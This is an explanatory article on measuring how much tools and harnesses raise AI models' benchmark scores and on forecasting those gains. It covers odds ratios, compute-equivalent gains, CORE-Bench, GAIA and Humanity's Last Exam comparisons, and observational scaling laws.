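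Percentage points are the easiest measure of a tool's benefit to read, but also the easiest to misuse. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a score of 40% has odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If a tool multiplies those odds by 2.25, they rise to 1.5, which is a score of 60%. For a model that starts at 80%, the same factor raises the odds from 4 to 9, which is a score of 90%. The tool adds 20 points to the first model's score and 10 to the second's, although it multiplies the odds equally. A forecaster who looks only at the points may conclude that tools are becoming less useful.

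Measuring gains in percentage points or as odds ratios can change which model appears to benefit more from tools. Bellam's smallest model went from 1.3% to 7.2%, a smaller gain in points than Qwen3-4B's but a larger odds ratio, about 6 against 2.1. Odds ratios are unstable when a score is close to 0% or 100%. In *AutoformBench*, a model solved 1 of 72 problems with only file operations and 38 with full tools, an odds ratio of about 79. One more success with only file operations would have cut the ratio to 39. A constant odds ratio is also only an assumption. It would fail for scores near 90% if a tenth of the tasks had faulty answer keys, because no tool could raise the score past that level.

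The natural logarithm of the odds is more convenient for arithmetic, because equal odds ratios become equal differences. The move from 40% to 60% is ln 1.5 − ln 0.67, or 0.81, and the move from 80% to 90% is ln 9 − ln 4, also 0.81.

A tool gain measured in log-odds can also be converted into months of model progress. Suppose that successive models, tested without tools on these same tasks, improve by 1.2 in log-odds each year, enough to raise a score from 40% to 69%. A tool gain of 0.81 then equals 0.81/1.2 = 0.68 years of progress, or about eight months. If the true gain could be anywhere from 9 to 31 points above a baseline of 40%, it equals between about 4 and 13 months of progress, not counting error in the trend.

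Expressing a gain from tools as a change in time horizon or in a capability index lets it be compared with trends across models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sets its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that METR measures. By that relation, a tool that doubled a model's time horizon would be worth about 5 points, but the relation was observed across different models and may not hold when one model gains a tool. Time horizons can also be used to measure gains from a harness. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that METR's earlier tests found those two specialised harnesses probably no better than METR's own.

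When cost matters, a comparison can instead hold the score fixed and measure the difference in price. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared harnesses on a public leaderboard of 18 models, measuring accuracy in log-odds. In the strongest cases, a harness built for the benchmark matched a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of performance falls roughly tenfold a year, so they equated this saving with about two years of progress. They stress that every figure depends on their baseline, a general harness that already lets the model run code. Against a baseline with no tool calls, many of the same harnesses would have looked far better.

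### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues wanted one unit for enhancements tested on unrelated benchmarks, so in December 2023 they used a four-step calculation to convert each gain into training compute.

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
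4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

On a chart of score against training compute, the gain from tools is the horizontal distance between the curves for models with and without them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates improvements in training methods the same way.

The third step is hard because nobody trains a large model just to find *C*′. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, looking for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger one without it. Their clearest case is Toolformer, which beat GPT-3 on facts, maths and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, just over 20 times Toolformer's roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Matching Toolformer without tools should take even more compute than GPT-3 had, so 20 is a lower bound on the gain for those tests. On question answering,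 the largest model Toolformer beat had about 7 times its compute, so the lower bound is 7. On translation, the tools brought no significant improvement, which makes the gain 1.

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a web browser. Neither of its two figures isolates the browser's effect. The first, about 13, comes from comparing eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing with a model 13 times larger. The second, more than 220, comes from a test of truthful answers in which the system also generated several answers and picked the best.

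Davidson and colleagues point out that a tool can match the effect of 20 times more training compute on one test without being as useful as that compute. A calculator helps only with arithmetic, whereas more compute tends to improve a model at almost everything. The compute-equivalent figure is also higher when extra compute barely raises the score, even if the enhancement barely raises it too. The figure is meaningless for tasks that no model can attempt without tools, such as running a program. Davidson and colleagues suspected that published papers favour benchmarks on which their methods do well. Toolformer's figure is weaker evidence because it compares models from different families.

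The method is fragile, as their own second estimate shows. They first put the gain from chain-of-thought prompting at more than 9 on many benchmarks, using a family of models whose largest members were trained on too little data for their size. With newer models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation failed.

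They calculated each gain at the model size used in the original experiment and chose not to extrapolate to other sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later defined the gain from a better training method as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). The better method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) compute to match what the older one achieves with *C*. If *f* is 3 for small models and 10 for large ones, a figure from small models understates the benefit at the frontier.

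The 2023 figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, so they don't belong in a current forecast. Epoch AI's later *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses the same unit to measure the gain from training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successors. The central estimate, which also draws on Anthropic's models, was about 10 times as much, within a range from 1 to 100. Part of that gain came from longer answers, so this estimate also has the unequal-budget problem. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI credited about half of the model's gain to the extra thinking.

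A compute multiple also converts into years of progress, but the number of years depends on whether progress means better methods alone or also includes growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a 20-fold gain equals ln 20/ln 6, or about 1.7 years of better methods. If developers also triple their training compute each year, the combined factor is 18 and the gain equals about one year of progress.

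### A checklist for a published gain

- Do both arms use the same model version, harness, reasoning setting and token limit?
- What could the model still do in the arm "without tools"? Text search and file access are tools too.
- Does the publication give both scores? From the difference alone, nobody can work out an odds ratio.
- How many tasks and repeat runs lie behind the figure, and does the interval exclude zero?
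- Does the gain survive a placebo, or a comparison at equal spending?
- Did anyone read the failed runs in both arms?
- Who chose the benchmark, and did the tool's developers tune the system on it?
- If the gain is a compute multiple, is it a lower bound or an estimate, and which models does it compare?

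## Whether the gain holds as models improve

A tool gain measured today belongs to today's model, while a forecaster needs the gain for a model that doesn't exist yet. The gain may stay the same, grow or shrink, and one formula covers all of these possibilities:

log-odds of success = a + bC + T(g + hC)

C is the model's capability, on any scale that rises as models improve. T is 1 when the model has tools and 0 when it doesn't. Without tools, the log-odds are *a* + *b*C, a straight line that starts at *a* and rises by *b* for each unit of capability. Tools add *g* + *h*C to the log-odds, so *g*, which is now in log-odds instead of points, is the gain for a model at C = 0, and *h* is how much the gain changes with each unit of capability. The odds ratio at capability C is e<sup>*g* + *h*C</sup>.

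The three invented models in the table below are spaced one unit of capability apart and score 20%, 50% and 80% without tools. The tool multiplies the weakest model's odds by 2.25, so *g* is 0.81.

| Without tools | With tools, h = 0 | With tools, h = 0.4 | With tools, h = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% | 95% | 80% |

When *h* is zero, the odds ratio is 2.25 for every model, but the gain in points still changes, from 16 to 19 to 10. When *h* is positive, the odds ratio is higher for better models, but the gain in points still falls from 27 to 15 between the last two rows. When *h* is negative, the odds ratio falls as models improve, and the gain reaches zero at C = −g/h, which in this example is just past the strongest model.

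If *h* equals −*b*, the line with tools is flat, so every model gets the same score with the tool. This might happen with a database that any model can query, on questions that only need a lookup. Past the point where the gain reaches zero, the formula predicts that the tool lowers scores. That can happen when a harness forces a strong model through unnecessary steps, but it is less likely when the model can choose not to call the tool.

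Forecasters who lack a good measure of capability can set C to the model's log-odds on the same tasks without tools. Then *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and the log-odds with tools rise by 1 + *h* for each one-unit rise in the log-odds without tools.

### Absorption

Developers may train a later model to do what a tool or harness did for earlier models. This is *absorption*, which Guo and colleagues call "internalization". Anthropic gave an example when it released Claude Fable 5. Earlier Claude models had struggled to play Pokémon even with a complex harness of helper tools, but Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed with a minimal harness, working from the images on the screen.

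Absorption looks like a negative *h* in a chart of gains, but it has a different cause. It depends on what developers choose to train, so it can appear suddenly with one release and affect one tool but not another. It also raises the score without tools by about as much as it lowers the gain, so a forecaster can easily count it twice.

In an invented example, a model scores 50% without tools (log-odds 0), and tools add 0.8 to its log-odds. Its successor gains 0.5 from general progress and another 0.4 from learning to do without tools half of what they used to add. It therefore scores 71% without tools (log-odds 0.9). Tools now add only 0.4, for a total of 1.3, or 79%. A forecaster who adds the old tool gain of 0.8 to the successor's 0.9 gets 1.7 and predicts 85%. If the successor had not absorbed any of the tool gain, it would have scored 62% without tools and the same 79% with them.

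Results for individual tasks can reveal absorption, which total scores can't show. Suppose a new model solves some tasks without the tool that the old model couldn't solve without it. If the old model could solve most of those tasks with the tool, the new model has probably absorbed part of the tool's work.

### A growing harness gain on CORE-Bench Hard

The best-known evidence for a growing gain comes from a change of harness. In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code from a published scientific paper and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. A Princeton team that runs a public leaderboard for the benchmark had tested every model in its own harness, CORE-Agent, to compare them on equal terms. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran four Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code. The team checked his results and published them in December 2025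 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Model | Release | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33% | 47% | 1.8 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51% | 42% | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44% | 62% | 2.1 | 0.9 to 4.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42% | 78% | 4.8 | 1.9 to 12 |

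The odds ratios suggest a positive *h*, but the intervals are wide because the test has only 45 tasks and each score comes from a single run. The intervals also treat each pair of scores as separate samples, and a task-by-task comparison would probably narrow them. Only the interval for Opus 4.5 excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no gain. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 the odds ratio grew about sevenfold, with an interval from 2 to 24. So the gain probably grew between those two models, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

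The reasoning settings also differed. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the CORE-Agent figures for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 come from runs marked "High", meaning a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens, while the Claude Code runs have no such label. Sonnet 4.5's best score outside Claude Code without the High setting was 38%, and using that as the baseline would raise its odds ratio from 2.1 to 2.7. Opus 4.1 scored 51% on the ordinary setting and at most 42% on High. That drop is as large as its apparent loss from moving to Claude Code, so its odds ratio, the only one below 1 in the table, may well be due to noise.

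All four models cost less to run in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, so higher spending doesn't explain the gains. Opus 4.5 cost $87 in Claude Code and at least $153 in CORE-Agent.

Faulty grading could also distort the trend. When the team checked Opus 4.5's failures in Claude Code by hand, it found that the grader had wrongly rejected 8 answers and that 1 task had become impossible. The corrected score was 95%. Many of the faults had gone unnoticed because weaker systems rarely got far enough to trigger them. Automatic grading may therefore underestimate the strongest systems most, and so underestimate how much the gain has grown. But the 95% doesn't belong in the table, because nobody regraded the other seven runs in the same way. Comparing it with the uncorrected 42% would give an odds ratio of about 29, which would partly reflect the change in grading.

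### Whether the baseline harness decides the answer

The Princeton team was unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have held back stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, much of the gain comes from instructions that lowered the baseline score.

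The CORE-Agent scores are some evidence for this. In order of model release, they were 33%, 51%, 44% and 42%, so the two models released after Opus 4.1 did not improve on its score. The Claude Code scores, however, rose from 42% for Opus 4.1 to 62% and then 78%. In the formula, *b* for CORE-Agent was about zero or negative after August 2025. It is unlikely that the models themselves had stopped improving at this work.

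In February 2026, METR produced a second baseline for the same model by measuring the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in METR's own Triframe, a harness in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. To see how much the results depended on chance, METR repeatedly resampled its data at random and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what two equally good harnesses would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Triframe is better but isn't statistically significant.

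METR's baselines were strong because it ran each model in the scaffold that had worked better in preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. To check whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary result. Some failures came from the specialised harnesses, which are mostly used by people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end and submitted a poor solution. METR had earlier tried Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 and found no major improvements. On METR's tasks, the gain from Claude Code has stayed near zero over several generations of models.

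If tuning had made Opus 4.5 much better in Claude Code generally, the benefit should have appeared on METR's tasks too. It didn't, which makes it more likely that CORE-Agent was a poor baseline for that model. The comparison is imperfect because METR used different tasks and measured time horizons instead of accuracy. Running Opus 4.5 in ReAct on CORE-Bench Hard would be a better test of the two explanations. A score near 78% would indicate that CORE-Agent had lowered the model's performance, while a score near 42% would indicate that the gain came from Claude Code.

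### Harness gains in controlled comparisons

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a case where a simple loop was the worst of three harnesses, so such a loop is not always a fair baseline. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and ran five models on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), three times each. The harnesses were ReAct, which is the simple loop; a planner-then-executor design, which writes a full plan before it acts; and Planner-Actor-Rater (PAR), in which the model also reviews its own answer and can send it back for more work.

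One hypothesis was that stronger models would depend less on the harness, and this held on the easier questions. From the weakest model to the strongest, the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. The gaps also shrink when converted to odds ratios (3.1, 2.0 and 1.2), so the decline isn't just an effect of measuring in points near the top of the scale. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for Opus 4.7.

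The best and worst harnesses can differ from model to model, so estimating *h* requires following one particular change of harness rather than the gap between best and worst. The next table shows the effect of switching from ReAct to PAR on the harder questions.

| Model | Score in ReAct | Odds ratio, faulty runs excluded | Odds ratio, faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
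| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Among the Claude models, the gain grows with capability when the calculation excludes runs interrupted by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the growth almost disappears. The fault affected only Anthropic's models, mostly in the two more structured harnesses. Excluding the interrupted runs is the better choice because the fault had nothing to do with ability, but doing so would overstate PAR's benefit if the fault tended to occur on hard questions. The two models from other companies scored highest in ReAct and gained least from PAR. Fitting a single *h* to all five models would therefore probably give a negative value, while fitting it to the Claude models alone would give a positive one.

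Starace's own analysis uses log-odds, as the formula does, but estimates a separate gain for each model instead of assuming that gains change linearly with capability. It provides strong evidence that the five models did not gain equally. Its main weakness is that ReAct had a full web browser, while the other harnesses had web search and a text editor. PAR and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so comparing those two isolates the harness's effect. Moving from PAR to planner-then-executor cut Haiku's odds to about a third, left Opus's nearly unchanged and doubled Gemini's. Perhaps a weak model writes a bad plan and is then stuck with it. All the models ran with reasoning turned off, so the gaps might differ in normal use.

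*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The study tested three models in two harnesses on tasks from eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance in success that the statistical analysis explained, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

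Those shares depend on which models and harnesses were compared. The models ranged from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), while the two harnesses were both simple loops that differed mainly in how the model called its tools. Models of similar strength, tested in one good harness and one bad one, could have produced very different shares. The study is good evidence that a minor change of harness won't make up for a weak model, but it doesn't measure whether harness gains grow or shrink as models improve.

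Another experiment in the same study bears more directly on *h*. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, which is about as much help as any harness could provide. One or two steps raised the success rate on routine work such as building a predictive model. On tasks such as determining a molecule's structure from its spectra, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. So the gain from help may stay near zero until the model is good enough to use it. That would look like a positive *h* among weak models, regardless of how the gain changed later among strong ones.

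On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs, the spread in scores across harnesses can narrow without any gain fading. The two published scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned earlier, 33% and 62%, are 29 points apart and have an odds ratio of about 3.3. R&D World (2026), in a table compiled from developers' documents, lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If a worse harness lowered that model's odds by the same factor, the model would still score about 86%, and the spread would have narrowed to 9 points with *h* at exactly zero.

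Changes to a benchmark can also shrink harness gains. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, used to penalise harnesses that were slow or needed a lot of memory. Version 4.0 has longer time limits and gives some tasks more memory and processing power, and Anthropic found that the choice of harness now affects scores less. A forecaster who compared harness gains between an old version and the new one could mistake the effect of these changes for absorption.

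### Scores with and without tools

CORE-Bench, GAIA and METR's test all measure harness gains, though the tools in GAIA's comparison were mismatched. To measure tool gains, a forecaster needs scores for successive models with and without the same tools. Humanity's Last Exam is one of the few benchmarks with several such pairs of scores. Its 2,500 questions cover dozens of subjects and were written to be hard for specialists and hard to answer with a quick search. In the version with tools, the model can search the web, open pages and run code. R&D World lists four of the pairs below. The other three, for Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, come from Vellum, which copied them from Anthropic's launch table.

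| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 1.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 1.34 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 1.39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 1.29 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 1.26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 1.19 |

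The odds ratio falls as the score without tools rises, so the fading form fits best. If C is each model's log-odds without tools, a straight line fitted to the six Claude models gives *g* = 0.35 and *h* = −0.31. By that estimate, when a model's log-odds without tools rise by 1, its log-odds with tools rise by about 0.69.

This estimate is less certain than it looks in the table. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point from the choice of questions, which gives *h* a standard error of roughly 0.17, so the data are only just consistent with a value of zero. The estimate is also biased towards negative values, because a model that happens to do well in its run without tools looks more capable and appears to gain less from tools, and both errors tilt the line downwards.

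The tools changed as well. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens, with its context summarized every 50,000 tokens, according to a page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic capped Fable 5.1 at 1 million tokens without summaries, and let it open only addresses that had appeared in its search results or on pages it had read. Part of the apparent fading of the gain may therefore come from the later model's tighter limits.

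Scores may also be near a ceiling. Among the six newest pairs in the table, every Claude model except Opus 4.8 scores between 63.6% and 65.0% with tools. Suppose that 30% of the questions were out of reach for any current system because of faulty answers or missing information. Measured on the remaining 70%, the odds ratio would be 1.94 for both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, so the gain would no longer fade between them. The 30% is invented, and a score above 70% would rule it out, but the example shows how much the sign of *h* can depend on the assumed maximum score.

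Safety refusals can create a ceiling of this kind, because a search engine can't help with a question that the model won't answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on this exam in an independent test. In some tests an older model answered the refused questions instead, so the score combines the results of two models.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 has a second set of pairs, on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts. The conditions were better matched here, with the same maximum reasoning effort and five runs in each arm. The tools were a container holding the image and standard software libraries, plus a tool for cropping the image.

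| Model | Without tools | With tools | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 11.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 8.4 |

The gain from tools is very large and shrinks slowly as models improve. From the weakest model to the strongest, log-odds rose by 0.57 without tools and 0.25 with them, which makes *h* about −0.57. The test has only 100 tasks, so the 3-point rise with tools could be due to chance, but the gain should shrink if tools supply much of the ability. Opus 5 trails Fable 5.1 by 13 points without tools and by only 3 with them. Cropping and measuring an image in code replaces much of the visual skill that separates the models.

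Gains near the top of the scale are too noisy to help determine *h*. On ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, an odds ratio of 1.46. With four runs per problem, the difference is only 5 more successes in 196 runs.

Some gains from tools grow as models improve. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, letting them keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. The notes contain only what the model selects, so a better player gets more out of them. Yet Fable 5 no longer needed an elaborate harness to play Pokémon. A new model can therefore stop needing one form of help and make better use of another, and a single *h* for all tools would hide both changes.

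### Choosing h when data are thin

Most forecasters will have one or two pairs of scores for their own tool, and one pair contains no information about *h*. With so little data, the constant boost is a sensible starting point, because estimates of *h* from other tools fall on both sides of zero. When C is the log-odds without tools, these estimates range from about −0.6 on Chartography to about +0.6 for the Claude models' move to PAR on GAIA.

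How a tool helps gives some reason to forecast a change in the gain rather than none. Search engines, databases and image-processing software supply things that a weaker model lacks, so their gains are more likely to fade. The gain from a command line or a notebook depends on the model's skill in using it, so it is more likely to grow, at least until scores approach the ceiling. If a few worked examples produce part of the gain without the tool, developers can probably train that part into the next model, and the forecaster should expect the tool to add less to that model's score.

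With several pairs, a forecaster can estimate *h* and then pull the estimate towards zero according to how uncertain it is:

h used = h estimated × s²/(s² + e²)

Here *e* is the standard error of the estimate and *s* is the typical size of *h* across tools. Given the range above, 0.4 is a reasonable value for *s*. For Humanity's Last Exam, with an estimate of −0.31 and a standard error of 0.17, the formula keeps 85% of the estimate and gives −0.26. An estimate with a standard error of 0.8 would keep only a fifth of its value. This adjustment deals only with random error, so it doesn't correct the bias that a change of tools between models or a hidden ceiling would cause, however many questions the test had.

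Running the forecast with more than one value for the gain from tools is also worthwhile. Suppose a model scores 50% alone and 60% with tools, and a forecaster expects later models to score 70% and then 90% alone.

| Expected score without tools | h = −0.3 | h = 0 | h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73% | 78% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 96% |

The formula gives 87% for the lower left cell, which is less than the model scores alone. The table shows 90% on the assumption that the model can ignore a tool that no longer helps. If a harness forces the model to use the tool, 87% may be right.

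For the nearer model, the choice of *h* changes the forecast by 9 points, about as much as the original tool gain. For the later model, it changes the forecast by only 6 points, but the failure rate ranges from 10% to 4%. That range is more useful than the point change for estimating how often a person will need to correct the system.

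## Predicting tool-equipped scores from the underlying model

The formula for tool gains starts from a model's capability, C. For a model that doesn't exist yet, forecasters have to predict C before converting it into a score on tasks done with tools. They usually do this with a *two-step forecast*. They first fit a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from the release date or training compute, then fit an S-shaped curve to predict the score on one benchmark from that measure.

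### The two equations

C = p + qx

score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(a + bC)</sup>)

In the first equation, *x* is the date in years or the logarithm of training compute, *p* is capability at *x* = 0, and *q* is how fast capability rises with *x*. The second equation is equivalent to log-odds = *a* + *b*C. The values of *a* and *b* come from models that testers ran with tools, so the curve already includes the tool gain.

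Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's best model scores 140 on a capability index and that the best score rises by 12 points a year. If C is a model's score on the index, the best model *x* years from now will have C = 140 + 12*x*. Suppose also that ten models, all run with the same tools in the same harness, fit the line log-odds of solving a task = 0.1 × (C − 145), so a model that scores 145 solves half the tasks.

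1. In 18 months the best model should reach 140 + 12 × 1.5 = 158.
2. Its log-odds with tools should be 0.1 × (158 − 145) = 1.3.
3. Odds of e<sup>1.3</sup>, or 3.7 to 1, mean a score of 79%, compared with 38% for today's best model.

The same numbers also give a date for reaching a chosen score. A score of 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, which requires a capability of 167, and the trend reaches that in 27 months. If capability could rise by 9 to 15 points a year, the score in 18 months lies between 70% and 85%, and the date for 90% lies between 22 and 36 months away. That range extends further on the late side because growth 3 points a year slower than the trend delays the date by more than growth 3 points faster brings it forward.

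Putting the first equation into the second gives an S-curve in *x*, the same shape a forecaster would get by fitting scores to dates directly. The extra step doesn't make the forecast more flexible, but it lets the forecaster use more data. Every model with a known capability helps to fit the line, even if nobody has run it with tools, and every model that someone has run with tools helps to fit the curve, even if it was never near the frontier. A direct fit can use only the frontier models that someone has tested on that benchmark, and there may be only five of them.

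### Observational scaling laws

The method comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, a 2024 conference paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who wanted to study how abilities grow with scale without paying to train models. They collected the scores of 77 public pretrained models from 21 families on eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis to find a few underlying quantities that would account for most of the differences in scores. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

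Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute, so compute alone predicts poorly across families, and a measured capability works better as the input to the S-curve.

Ruan and colleagues then tested the curve on two sets of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They fitted it to the weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the top tenth. The squared errors they report correspond to errors of about 1.5 percentage points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. These are small for an extrapolation of more than 10 points, but the held-back models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other. Programming scores had the largest weight in both predictions.

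### Forecasting from a release date

Forecasters can't measure the capability of a model that hasn't been trained, so Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added a step that predicts capability from release date. They compared six ways to predict a benchmark score. Each started from either release date or training compute and predicted the score directly, through the first principal component, or through an Elo rating. The Elo ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

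They compared the paths on 38 models with scores on six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting each path to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
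|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting a capability measure from date, then the score from that measure, gave an error of 8.2 or 9.5 points, depending on the measure, compared with 12.5 points when predicting the score directly from date. The intermediate step didn't always help, since predicting from compute through Elo had the largest error of the six methods. With so few frontier models in each group, the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 points may well be noise. Pimpale and colleagues chose to forecast from date through Elo because nearly every frontier model has an Elo rating, while developers had mostly stopped publishing training compute.

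The backtest has two weaknesses that matter more than the small sample. Some of its test windows were only two months long, so it is weak evidence of how accurate year-ahead forecasts are. All six benchmarks were also ordinary question-and-answer or instruction tests, so the errors in the table are for predictions about models without tools. Nobody had checked whether the method does as well on agents.

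Pimpale and colleagues then ran 17 models on two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) and Cybench (cybersecurity exercises). They gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For a third benchmark, RE-Bench (research-engineering tasks in machine learning), they used METR's scores for eight models. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the human experts' baseline.

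Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33% on SWE-bench Verified, mentioned earlier, came from this simple harness, and its 62.2% came from the best public system known to use the model. A single curve couldn't describe both scores, so the team made two forecasts. The *low-elicitation* forecast estimates what a model will do when nobody has tuned the system around it, and it used only scores from the simple harness. The *high-elicitation* forecast added scores from public leaderboards, where developers had written prompts for the benchmark, let the system retry or used more computing on each task.

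| Forecast for January 2026 | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none |

Their central forecast was that systems would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with high elicitation (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) and in January 2028 with low elicitation. Harness builders' work thus moved the forecast date forward by almost two years. For Cybench, the dates were December 2026 with high elicitation and June 2027 with low. They forecast that systems would reach the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

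Only the model changes along the low curve, but along the high curve the harness changes as well, usually from one data point to the next. The high curve's slope therefore mixes progress in models with progress in harnesses, and extending it assumes that developers will keep improving their harnesses for that benchmark at the same pace relative to models. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the gap on Cybench is smaller because people had put far less work into that benchmark. If so, a burst of interest in Cybench would push scores above the high curve without any change in the models.

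They listed another reason both forecasts might be too low. Nearly all their models came before developers began training models to reason at length, and the equations leave out the computation a model uses while answering.

### When general tests stop separating models

The second step assumes that models of equal general capability do about equally well with tools. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) found large exceptions when they compared pretrained models' scores on general tests with the finished versions' scores on agent benchmarks in *APTBench*. Most of the correlations they calculated were negative. Six models within two points of each other on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on a test of school mathematics where DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet all three did about equally well at software repair.

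This result is compatible with that of Ruan and colleagues because the two groups studied different ranges of capability. Ruan's models ranged from very weak ones up to GPT-4, and across such a wide range almost any test ranks models in roughly the right order. Most models in the later comparison scored between 80 and 90 on the general tests, and differences in that range are a poor guide to how well a model plans or uses a tool. Forecasters working at the frontier face the same problem. They can address it with a capability measure on which the best models still score well below the maximum, or one built from skills closer to the agent's work.

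*APTBench* turns records of agents or people completing real tasks into questions that a pretrained model can answer without following instructions. In one question, the model is given the first steps of a software repair and chooses the best next step from a list. In another, it writes the next command. The wrong options are often altered copies of the right one, such as a set-up plan with a step missing or two steps swapped. The benchmark has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on research using the web.

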